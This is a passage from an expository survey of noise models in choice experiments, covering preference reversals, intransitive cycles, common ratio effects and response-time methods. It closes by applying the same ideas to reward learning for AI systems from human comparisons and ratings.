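This is a standard cycle, which is the counterpart in choices to a standard reversal. For options arranged like these, regret theory rules out the nonstandard cycle, in which all three preferences are the opposite.

Participants made 14 to 29 cycles per hundred people, depending on the set. Standard cycles outnumbered nonstandard ones in all ten sets, and the difference was significant in seven. Of the 200 people, 98 made only standard cycles, 19 only nonstandard ones, 11 both and 72 neither. The experimenters had made accidental cycles less likely by usually printing the three choices on one sheet and letting people revise their answers. They concluded that random error could not explain the pattern.

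Braga reports that in an earlier experiment by the same three economists, from 1989, 93 people made only choices, while another 93 priced the same bets and chose between them. The economists used the prices to predict how the second group would have chosen between each bet and a preset sum. The predictions implied about 12 standard cycles and 6 nonstandard ones, close to the first group's 14 and 4. Intransitive preferences could therefore account for the prices in this experiment without any response-mode bias. But its reversals were unusually balanced, with 28 standard and 15 nonstandard, and the safe bets had lower odds than in most experiments.

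How often cycles occur also depends on how the options are displayed. In 1998, Starmer and Sugden stopped lining up the prizes by ticket number and showed each option separately. Standard cycles became less common, though they still outnumbered nonstandard ones. This result fits regret theory, because the new format makes it harder to compare prizes ticket by ticket. Braga thinks it also makes random error an unlikely explanation, but the change of format could have altered how often people make mistakes.

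Whatever causes the cycles, regret theory cannot explain strong reversals. According to the theory, someone who prefers the safe bet to the long shot must also prefer a certain payment of the safe bet's top prize to the long shot, because that payment is never less than what the safe bet pays. She should therefore price the long shot below that prize.

### How mistakes can produce one-sided cycles

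Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, argued that error could have produced the imbalance after all, if people make mistakes more often on some questions than on others. In eight of the ten sets, the most common ranking ran from the safest option to the riskiest. In the example above, someone with that ranking prefers the sure sum to the safe bet and the safe bet to the long shot. If her only mistake is choosing the long shot over the sure sum, her answers form a standard cycle. A nonstandard cycle requires mistakes on both of the other questions. With an error rate of 10% on every question, she makes a standard cycle 8.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a nonstandard one 0.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9).

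The claim that random error must produce equal numbers of both cycles is therefore wrong, but equal error rates still do not fit the 1991 data. If the error rate is *e* on every question, a person with any transitive ranking makes a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*), and at most a share 1 − *e* of those cycles can be standard. Participants made 169 standard and 35 nonstandard cycles in 1,000 sets of answers. To produce that many cycles, *e* would have to be about 29%, so at most 71% of them could be standard, but 83% were.

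Unequal error rates remove this limit. If the same person chooses wrongly between the long shot and the sure sum 20% of the time, and never errs on the other questions, she makes standard cycles 20% of the time and no nonstandard ones. This pattern is odd, because she errs most when choosing between her favorite and least favorite options, which should be her easiest choice if Fechnerian error has a constant size. Choices involving long shots do tend to be more variable, so the assumption is not absurd, but it cannot be tested with the 1991 experiment because subjects answered each question only once.

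### What noise does to the diagnosis

A badly placed sure sum can also make transitive preferences look intransitive. In Loomes and Pogrebna's example of unequal noise, the two bets have the same choice-implied value, but when offered a sure sum somewhat above that value, people still pick the long shot 27% of the time and the safe bet only 7% of the time. Among 100 such people, an experimenter would expect about 12 standard cycles and 3 nonstandard ones. The usual binomial test would reject equal frequencies at the 5% level, although everyone's core preferences are transitive.

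The same probabilities also distort the classification of reversals. Suppose someone has made a standard reversal, with the sure sum between her prices, and then makes new choices between each bet and that sum. She takes the money both times with probability 0.73 × 0.93, or 68%, so she will usually appear to have overpriced the long shot. The table gives the same calculation for a sum at the bets' common value and for one equally far below it, assuming symmetric noise.

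| Diagnosis | Sum above the common value | Sum at the common value | Sum below the common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced long shot | 68% | 25% | 2% |
| Underpriced safe bet | 2% | 25% | 68% |
| Both | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Cycle in choices | 25% | 25% | 5% |

In the first column, about as many cases are classed as overpricing as Tversky and colleagues found, even though prices are unbiased. This happens because the experimenter has selected occasions when the long shot's price happened to be high, and a fresh choice is likely to be closer to the person's typical view. A large share of "overpriced" long shots is therefore not in itself evidence of systematic overpricing. The stronger evidence in their experiment is that standard reversals outnumbered nonstandard ones by 45% to 4%. If prices varied symmetrically around the same value for both bets, the two kinds would be equally common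 before the experimenter introduced a sure sum.

### Repeating the whole set of choices

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators separate real cycles from mistakes by asking people to make the same choices more than once. In their true-and-error models, each person can have any pattern of true preferences, including a cycle, and each question has its own error rate. The true pattern stays the same within a block of questions in these models, and mistakes are independent, so the error rates again follow from how often people change their answer to the same question within a block.

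Suppose 8.1% of people make a standard cycle the first time they answer three questions. This could happen because everyone has the safest-to-riskiest ranking and errs 10% of the time, or because 8.1% of people truly have cyclic preferences and nobody makes mistakes. The experimenter has to repeat the questions to distinguish these explanations. Only 0.081², or 0.7%, of people should make the cycle both times if errors cause it, whereas all of the original 8.1% should repeat it if their preferences are truly cyclic.

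Three questions asked twice have 64 possible combinations of answers, which give 63 independent proportions. The model has ten free parameters, which are three error rates and seven of the shares of the eight true patterns. That leaves 53 degrees of freedom to test it, whereas the error models that fitted three parameters to three proportions had none.

*Risky decision making* (2016) applied this approach. The raw answers replicated earlier findings of apparent intransitivity quite well, but according to the true-and-error model, very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences. The paper also calls the 1991 evidence for regret cycles indecisive. Its own lotteries tested a different source of intransitivity, a tendency to simplify options before comparing them, so the result does not show that the regret cycles were mistakes. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) had also found no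 consensus that any situation produces substantial violations of transitivity.

Repeating blocks also guards against a mistake that comes from averaging. Suppose a person's ranking changes from day to day, and she spends a third of her days with each of these:

- long shot, sure sum, safe bet
- sure sum, safe bet, long shot
- safe bet, long shot, sure sum

Her preferences are never cyclic. Yet over many days, she chooses the long shot over the sure sum, the sure sum over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a standard cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her answers within each day would show that she was transitive throughout.

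*Testing Transitivity* (2021) presented each choice to 22 people 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, and fitted a separate true-and-error model to each person. Fourteen people showed signs that their true preferences had changed during the study. Most people's answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. The study had too few participants to show much about how common such preferences are in general, but mistakes alone do not seem to explain all intransitive choices.

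## How the assumed form of noise changes conclusions about risk preferences

Birnbaum's finding that few people have cyclic preferences depends on his error model, since any test of stable preferences must assume something about noise. Answers may contradict a theory only because the noise model paired with it is wrong, and a flexible noise model may allow a false theory to fit the answers. This matters for preference reversals because researchers often judge whether a price is too high by comparing it with a value estimated from choices.

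### One set of choices, two levels of risk aversion

In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) reanalyzed 7,928 choices between gambles by 253 Danish adults. They assumed that the utility of an amount *m* is *m*^(1 − *ω*)/(1 − *ω*), where *ω* is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for a more cautious one. They fitted two models to the choices, both with a small tremble. Adding Fechnerian noise to the utilities gave an *ω* of 0.66, while adding noise to *ω* itself, which is a form of random preference, gave 0.75.

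The difference is small for most purposes. An even chance of 4,000 or 500 kroner, one of the gambles in the experiment, is worth about 1,690 kroner at the first value and 1,615 at the second. The difference is larger for the most cautious fifth of the sample, whose estimates of 1.47 and 1.87 make the same gamble worth about 1,110 and 930 kroner.

Apesteguia and Ballester trace the gap to a flaw in the Fechnerian version. They use a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. Anyone with an *ω* above about 0.19 prefers the $5. The table shows the chance of choosing the gamble for increasingly cautious people, with logistic noise of a fixed size in each model.

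| Risk aversion (*ω*) | Value of the gamble to her | Chooses it, Fechnerian error | Chooses it, random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% | 0.1% |

With Fechnerian error, the chance of choosing the gamble rises again once *ω* passes about 0.75. Someone who values the gamble at $1.05 would take it over $5 more often than someone who values it at $2.80. This is because a higher *ω* flattens the utility function, shrinking the utility difference between $1 and $5 toward zero while the noise stays the same size, so a very cautious person appears almost indifferent. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with either of the two standard utility families, the chance of choosing the riskier gamble eventually rises with *ω* for every pair in which one gamble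 is riskier and neither dominates.

If someone takes this gamble a third of the time, an economist therefore cannot tell whether that person's *ω* is about 0.32 or 2. The random preference model avoids this problem because the person takes the gamble only when the *ω* she draws is below 0.19, which happens less often the higher her typical *ω* is.

Letting the size of the noise vary helps the Fechnerian model fit cautious people, but the estimates become hard to interpret. The estimated precision parameter, which is higher when there is less noise, was 0.275 for the whole Danish sample and 128.8 for the most cautious fifth. In the random preference model, the corresponding estimates were 2.5 and 2.7.

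Before adding noise, Wilcox's contextual utility divides the utility difference between the two options by the utility range between the best and worst outcomes in the pair. This works for the $60 gamble. As *ω* rises from 0.75 to 3, the preference for the $5 grows from 18% to 86% of that range, so the chance of taking the gamble keeps falling. But Apesteguia and Ballester show that the method can fail when the gambles have more than three possible outcomes.

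The choice of noise model does not always matter this much. Estimates of the same Danes' yearly discount rate, which measures impatience, were 27% and 26% under the two kinds of noise. But the choice matters a great deal for gambles with a small chance of winning. With the utility function above, a 20% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing is worth 35 cents at an *ω* of 0.66 and 6 cents at 0.75. A percentage estimate of overpricing, like the 293% that Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani report, can be very sensitive to such differences in *ω*.

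### Choosing a theory and a noise model together

Blavatskyy fitted several noise models to the choices of 53 people who each faced the same 100 pairs of lotteries five times. He combined each noise model with expected utility and with rank-dependent utility. His own model, stronger utility, limits Fechnerian errors so that people rarely choose a dominated lottery. With expected utility, it fit significantly better than ordinary Fechnerian error for 22 people and better than contextual utility for 10. With rank-dependent utility, the numbers were 26 and 13. It did not fit significantly worse for anyone in these comparisons.

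Whether stronger utility fit better than Blavatskyy's 2009 model depended on the theory used with them. With expected utility, the 2009 model fit better for four people and worse for two, under the stricter of two penalties for extra parameters. With rank-dependent utility, each model fit better for three people. These numbers are very small, but the reason for the change is clear. The 2009 model can produce some well-known violations of expected utility through noise alone, whereas stronger utility needs a theory that distorts probabilities to produce them, so the 2009 model loses its advantage when the theory does this.

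Carbone and Hey had similarly found that the better error model depended on the theory and on the person. Braga reports that the 2002 analysis by Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, which favored random preference with a tremble, also found that rank-dependent utility did better than expected utility. Expected utility therefore still did worse when the noise was modeled more realistically. However, the estimated rank-dependent preferences moved toward expected utility during the experiment, a change that a single estimate from the whole session would miss.

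Blavatskyy cites his 2010 work with Pogrebna for the point that a theory's measured fit depends critically on how the economist makes it probabilistic.

### Noise that looks like a violation of expected utility

The common ratio effect is one of the best-known pieces of evidence against expected utility. Suppose people choose between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £40, and then between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both. But many people take the sure £30 and then the 20% chance of £40, while few do the opposite. As with preference reversals, the evidence is that one kind of inconsistency is more common than the other.

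Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice*, show how noise could make the usual pattern of choices more common than its opposite. If 100 people each choose the safer option with probability 93% in the first pair and 74% in the second, about 24 will show the usual pattern, choosing the safer option only in the first pair, and about 5 will choose it only in the second.

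Whether these numbers contradict expected utility depends on the assumed form of the noise. If each person draws an expected utility ordering at random, dividing both chances by four never changes which option an ordering favors, so the two choice probabilities should be equal and the numbers contradict the theory. With Fechnerian error, the division also cuts the utility difference to a quarter, which makes mistakes more common. If the noise is normal and equally large in both pairs, a probability of 93% falls to 64%, a bigger drop than in the example.

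In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this ambiguity by asking for valuations. For example, a person states the sure sum that is as good to her as an 80% chance of $30. She also states how large a prize must be for a 25% chance of winning it to be as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. Among 900 online participants, they found no systematic difference. They then gave the same people paired choices and showed how noise can create a common ratio effect even in those whose valuations show no common ratio preference.

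### Whether paired valuations are safe

Preference reversals give reason to doubt this remedy, because it replaces choices with valuations, which seem to be more biased. Some biases would cancel, however. Suppose both valuations should be $19.20, but the person starts from the $30 prize each time and adjusts only 90% of the way down. She states $20.28 both times, so the comparison still works. The bias would not cancel in a preference reversal experiment, because the two bets have different prizes.

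*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) shows that Fechnerian noise, even when unbiased, distorts average valuations unless people are risk-neutral. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root. In the first task, she states the sure amount that is as good to her as an 80% chance of $30, which is $19.20 without noise. The second task divides both chances by four, so she states the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $30. Without noise, her answer would again be $19.20. If the noise in her utility has a standard deviation of 0.4, her average answer is about $19.40 in the first task and $21.80 in the second. The averages rise because converting utility back into dollars stretches high answers more than low ones. The rise is larger in the second task because dividing the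 chances by four makes the same noise four times as large relative to the expected utility of the prize.

This bias would create a common ratio effect in a risk-averse person, so it does not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. They also compared how often each valuation was higher, which avoids the stretching. That test requires a symmetry assumption about the errors in the two tasks. Echenique and Tserenjigmid construct correlated errors that can produce any result. Their construction is artificial, but it shows that valuations need a noise model just as choices do.

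*Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* provides experimental evidence that noise in valuations is not centered on the true value. Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people value pairs of bets with equal expected values on four scales. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. When participants stated what prize, at a 20% chance, would be as good as a bet, most valued the $30 bet more. When they stated what chance of winning $30 would be as good, most valued the $3 bet more. 66% of participants ranked the pair differently on these two scales. If their preferences were stable and the noise was independent and unbiased, each person would be at least as likely to rank the pair the same way on both scales as to rank it differently, so this figure could exceed 50% only by chance.

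In Shubatt and Yang's explanation, people narrow down a bet's value by comparing the bet with possible answers, and the answers that are hard to compare with the bet pull the valuation toward the middle of their range. The level of a valuation is then unreliable, but the difference between two valuations is informative if both are equally difficult. McGranaghan and colleagues' method meets this condition in the model, because dividing all the chances by four leaves the difficulty unchanged. The method would be less reliable if people found sure sums easier to think about than small chances of winning.

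### What a majority of choices can establish

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep paired choices but count a violation only when the majority switches. If most people choose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, ordinary Fechnerian error cannot explain the switch, because it never makes the less preferred option the more likely choice. In Kahneman and Tversky's original demonstration, 80% chose the sure sum in the first pair and 65% chose the riskier option in the second. Of 143 experiments in a recent survey, 41% had a switch in this direction and 7% had the opposite switch.

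In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, each kind of switch occurred in 10% of cases. One reason this differs from earlier results is that earlier experimenters had usually set the sure sum at 75–100% of the risky option's expected value, where a switch is easiest to find. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances for a simulated person who violates expected utility, and she switched in only 10.5% of them. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) have since explored the possible combinations more widely in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* and found regularities that also contradict the leading alternatives to expected utility.

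A switch in the majority is stronger evidence than a mere imbalance, but it isn't proof. In a 2017 cautionary note, Bhatia and Loomes drew attention to noise in the inputs to a choice, such as a person's attitude to risk. Such noise can combine with errors in the choice itself. Suppose someone's utility for $*x* is *x*^0.8 in 60% of her decisions and *x*^1.2 in the other 40%, and her comparisons of the options include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

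| Her attitude at the time | Chooses a sure $10 over a 50% chance of $20 | Chooses a 25% chance of $10 over a 12.5% chance of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious (60% of decisions)** | 95% | 66% |
| **Bold (40% of decisions)** | 0% | 12% |
| **Overall** | 57% | 44% |

The majority choice switches, although both utility functions obey expected utility and the noise favors neither option. When she is cautious, she likes the safer option only slightly more, so dividing the chances by four makes her choice close to random. When she is bold, the utility difference is larger, so she still usually chooses the riskier option. The same figures would describe a population in which 60% of people are always cautious and 40% always bold. Echenique and Tserenjigmid exclude this case in their proofs by assuming that majority choices follow a single expected utility ranking.

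In a mixture of this kind, Fechnerian error cannot reduce the share choosing the safer option by more than half, so Kahneman and Tversky's 80% could fall to 40% but not to the 35% they found. But sampling error could account for the last five percentage points.

If a test allows people to make mistakes up to half the time on any question, however strong their preference, hardly any experiment could contradict expected utility, and few published ones would. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on someone who violates the theory. This test detected the violation in 3 of them, whereas the majority test detected it in 9,727.

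Loomes and Pogrebna avoided pooling different people by asking each participant the same questions four times, with safer prizes ranging from £16 to £36. They could then compare the prizes at which each person switched in the original and scaled-down pairs. Under expected utility with ordinary noise, the two prizes should be the same. Most participants' departures from the theory were too systematic for such noise to explain, but cumulative prospect theory, the most popular alternative, did not fit well either.

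### Using response times to recover preferences

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's *Time Will Tell* (2021) offers a way to infer a preference without specifying a utility function or the distribution of the noise. An experimenter asks someone the same question many times and records how long each answer takes. Let *p* be the share of her answers that favor the safer option, *F*(*t*) the fraction of those answers that she gives within *t* seconds, and *G*(*t*) the same fraction for the riskier option. The method infers a preference for the safer option if

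*p* × *F*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*(*t*) at every time *t*.

In other words, within any time limit, people must have chosen the safer option at least as often as the riskier one. The method relies on people deciding faster when the options differ more in value to them at that moment. Choosing the safer option more often overall is not enough, because lopsided noise might give it many slight advantages and the riskier option a few large ones. But the choices of the riskier option would then be quick, and the condition would fail. This should happen in the example with changing attitudes, where the riskier choices are the easy ones, and we could then draw no conclusion from the method.

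Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, applied this to 115 students in Zürich who made each choice 11 times. One choice was between a sure 16 francs and an 80% chance of 21 francs. Another divided both chances by four, giving a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. The condition revealed a preference in 89% of cases. Among students with a revealed preference in both pairs, 9–14% preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, depending on the prizes, but 52–65% preferred it when the chances were divided by four. These violations of expected utility are hard to attribute to noise, although eleven answers are not many for estimating two distributions of response times.

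The method revealed preferences more often in pairs with a sure sum (93%) than in scaled-down pairs (86%). If that means sure sums are easier to evaluate, McGranaghan and colleagues' two valuation tasks may not be equally difficult. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also question the symmetry assumption behind those valuations. Symmetric noise would always satisfy the response-time condition, but the condition failed in 23–43% of cases in three other datasets. Some of these failures could be due to chance in small samples.

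Response times cannot show whether choosing has its own bias. The method assumes that errors average out to zero within each pair, so an attraction to sure sums that arises only in choosing would count as a preference. The students' choices could then violate expected utility while McGranaghan and colleagues' valuations do not, even if noise caused neither result. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* supports this possibility. In that experiment, the most common choices showed the common ratio effect, but the most common ratings of how happy people would be with each option were consistently risk-averse.

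## Learning one reward from choices and ratings with separate noise levels

Developers of AI systems also have to infer values from inconsistent answers. Many train their systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in ways that earn a high reward, a number that measures how good a piece of behavior is. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula that captures what people want from a chatbot or a household robot in every situation. Developers therefore collect human feedback, such as choices between two replies or ratings of single replies, and use it to fit a reward model, a function that estimates the reward for a piece of behavior. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

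The problem resembles a preference reversal experiment. The reward corresponds to the core preference, and a rating, like a price, is a number given to one option at a time. A person may choose one reply but rate the other higher. A developer who wants to use both choices and ratings then needs a stochastic specification for each.

### The Bradley–Terry model as Fechnerian error

Most developers assume that a person picks reply A over reply B with probability

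Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])),

where *r* is the reward and *β* is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably choices follow the reward. If *β* is 0, every choice is a coin toss. If *β* is 1, people pick the better reply 73% of the time when its reward is higher by one unit, 88% when it is higher by two, and 98% when it is higher by four. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two options, each chosen with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × reward), researchers usually speak of Boltzmann-rational choice.

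*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person's impression of each reply is its reward plus an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with slightly fatter tails. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore Hey and Orme's Fechnerian model with the normal noise replaced by logistic noise that has a standard deviation of about 1.8/*β*.

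### Adding ratings

The simplest model of a rating *y* for a reply *x* is the reward plus normal noise with standard deviation *σ*. If all answers are independent once the reward is given, the joint likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the comparisons by the probability densities of the ratings:

*L*(*r*, *β*, *σ*) = ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)])) × ∏ (1 / (*σ*√(2π))) exp(−(*y* − *r*(*x*))² / (2*σ*²)).

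The first product runs over comparisons and the second over ratings. Maximizing this likelihood is the same as minimizing

∑ ln(1 + exp(−*β*[*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)])) + ∑ [(*y* − *r*(*x*))² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*].

The same *r* appears in both sums, so the joint likelihood, like the economists' error models, assumes that one reward underlies every kind of answer. It has no term for a response-mode bias, so it treats any conflict between choices and ratings as random error.

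### What the answers can identify

Choice probabilities depend only on *β* times the difference in reward, so they stay the same if we add a constant to every reward, or if we double every reward and halve *β*. If people pick a reply 88% of the time, its advantage may be two units with a *β* of 1, or one unit with a *β* of 2. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons whether people are careful and see a small difference or are careless and see a large one.

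Developers usually avoid the problem by leaving *β* out, which sets it to 1. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model trained on human comparisons with the plain Bradley–Terry formula. Setting *β* to 1 is harmless for ranking replies, but it matters more when developers combine the reward with something else. Chatbot training usually subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty.

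Ratings can fix the scale if the developer knows how rewards translate into ratings. The joint likelihood above takes one rating point as the unit of reward, so *β* measures how reliably people choose a reply that is one point better. But going from one star to two may take a larger increase in reward than going from four to five. If the developer has to estimate the reward thresholds between star ratings, the data no longer fix the scale, because doubling the rewards, the thresholds and the rating noise while halving *β* leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. She can then estimate the noise in ratings only relative to the noise in comparisons.

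To estimate *σ*, a developer also needs either several ratings of the same reply or a reward model too simple to reproduce every error in the ratings. If each reply has only one rating and the model is flexible enough to reproduce them all, the best-fitting *σ* is zero.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose money as the scale. They point out that people nearly always prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two improvements similar rewards. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people what they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, for over 25,000 pairs, and fitted differences in reward to the stated amounts by minimizing squared error.

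They tested the idea on pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, few enough for people to say which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favored the preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that single choices lack. But nobody had to pay the amounts they stated, and answers in a clear unit can still be biased, as the prices people put on long shots show.

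Whitfill and Slocum also argue, less convincingly, that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the stated amounts do not follow a logistic distribution. The model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair, but their distribution covers thousands of different pairs, some with much larger true differences than others.

Response times are another possible source of information. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns how strong a preference is from how quickly people choose. This relies on people choosing more slowly when the options are close in value, a link that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used.

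### How the noise sets the weights

Suppose ten people compare replies A and B, and seven pick A. Ten others rate both replies, and B's average rating is half a point higher. Let *d* be the reward for A minus the reward for B. If *β* and *σ* are known, the best estimate of *d* solves

*β*[7 − 10 × Pr(A over B)] = 10(*d* + 0.5) / (2*σ*²).

The left side is how strongly the comparisons pull the estimate toward A, and the right side is how strongly the ratings pull it toward B. The estimate is the value at which the two sides are equal.

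| Rationality parameter *β* | Rating noise *σ* | *d* from comparisons alone | *d* from ratings alone | *d* from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.85 | −0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | −0.50 | 0.10 |

In the first row, B comes out slightly ahead. A comes out ahead if the ratings are twice as noisy or *β* is twice as high. The answers are the same in all three rows, so the assumed noise alone determines which reply the chatbot learns to give.

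When the replies are close in value, each comparison provides roughly *β*²/4 of information about *d*, and each pair of ratings provides 1/(2*σ*²), where information is the inverse of the variance. With *β* and *σ* both at 1, a pair of ratings gets as much weight as two comparisons. If *σ* rises to 2 and *β* stays at 1, one comparison gets as much weight as two pairs of ratings.

### Feedback as a choice

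By 2020, researchers were inferring rewards from many kinds of behavior, including demonstrations, verbal instructions and people pushing a robot's arm. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gave this approach its general form by showing how to treat all of these as Boltzmann-rational choices. For each kind of feedback, the researcher specifies which options the person had and which robot behavior each option stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot finishing its planned route. Switching the robot off is therefore a choice between those two behaviors, even though nobody asked the person to compare them.

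Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as in the joint likelihood above. All of the probabilities depend on one reward function, but each kind of feedback has its own rationality parameter. Their list of feedback types does not include numerical ratings. The closest type is praise or punishment, which they interpret as a choice between what the robot did and what the person had expected it to do. They interpret it this way because experiments had found that people praise and punish relative to their expectations. If ratings work the same way, the rating of a reply depends partly on what the rater expected, and the simple model of reward plus noise leaves that out.

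### Measuring rationality for each kind of feedback

The formula allowed a separate *β* for each signal, but researchers mostly used one fixed value for all of them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their main simulations, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, and a reward function gives each color a value. A simulated person demonstrates a route, compares two routes, or stops the robot partway along one.

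To measure *β*, they first had the simulated person give five answers for each of four known reward functions. They then used the fitted *β* to infer an unknown reward function from five new answers. Using known rewards solves the identification problem because the size of the reward is not in doubt. Berg and colleagues had used a similar method when they paid people in points. The unknown reward functions also had a fixed overall size.

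When feedback was very noisy, the fitted *β* gave much better results than a default of 1, and nearly matched the true value. Assuming too high a *β* was more harmful than assuming too low a *β*. Suppose the true reward favors route A by one unit, but the person picks route B. Under the true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 27% if the robot assumes a *β* of 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes a *β* of 10. With the higher *β*, the robot will therefore abandon the true reward function for almost any other that favors B. Too low a *β* only leaves the robot uncertain for longer.

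Setting *β* too low can still hurt learning when the robot chooses what to ask. In one simulation, the true *β* was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for everything did worse, largely because it chose its questions badly. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that no fixed order is reliable, because comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are noisy, even if the noise level is the same for both.

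A fitted *β* often helped even when the simulated person's errors were systematic. When a robot learned from demonstrations by someone who was both shortsighted and overly focused on extreme rewards, it lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behavior with the default *β*, 11% with the fitted *β*, and 5% with a correct model of the biases. Fitting *β* made little difference when the person was too optimistic about chance events.

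They also ran a study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard to give, because the marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the participant was too slow. Fitting *β* improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could select the type of feedback (p = 0.0001).

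Participants could see the reward function on the screen, so the study measured how well people carry out a known goal. People who first have to work out what they want may make different mistakes, and there is no obvious way to calibrate those. The experiments also did not include ratings.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings. They used ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving tasks, and 10,000 items of each kind of feedback. For ratings, they divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and scored each 50-step clip from 1 to 10. They fitted the ratings by minimizing squared error and the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. The other kinds were demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations)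 and comparisons between descriptions.

To imitate human error, they added normal noise to the ratings, cut off at the ends of the scale. For comparisons, they added noise to the rewards and reversed the answer whenever the noise changed which reward was higher, so pairs with similar rewards were the most likely to flip, as with Fechnerian error. They note that an influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues had instead used a tremble, flipping 10% of comparisons at random.

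In several environments, other kinds of feedback worked as well as comparisons or better, but combining them had mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and averaged the predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain models. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it only matched the average single kind or did slightly worse.

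The simulations averaged predictions from separate reward models, so they did not test the joint likelihood, which would fit one reward function to all the answers. The weights came from disagreement among copies of a model, which shows how uncertain its predictions are but does not directly measure how noisy the feedback is. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also had to rescale the predictions before averaging them because the reward models used different scales. The mixed results are still a warning, because all the simulated feedback came from the same underlying reward, either directly or through expert systems trained on it, and human feedback may not.

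### Current practice with language models

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia researchers had annotators rate two replies on five-point scales and then say which was better and by how much. The gap in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. Even when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons picked up differences that the rating scale was too coarse to show. The high correlation is weaker evidence that ratings and comparisons agree than it looks, because annotators may have chosen the reply that matched the ratings they had just given. That would also violate the independence assumption in the joint likelihood.

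Wang and colleagues removed much of the noise before training instead of modeling it. For each pair of replies, they averaged the three most similar answers. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those answers were far apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to no preference. This raised a measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, although the annotators' answers had not changed. The filtering also discards information, because in a Fechnerian model disagreement is a sign that two replies are close in value.

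A reward model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two replies. Training on ratings alone gave 93.0%, and the best result from comparisons alone was 92.7%. This training method has no explicit noise level for either source. How much the ratings count depends on how far the second round of training moves the model.

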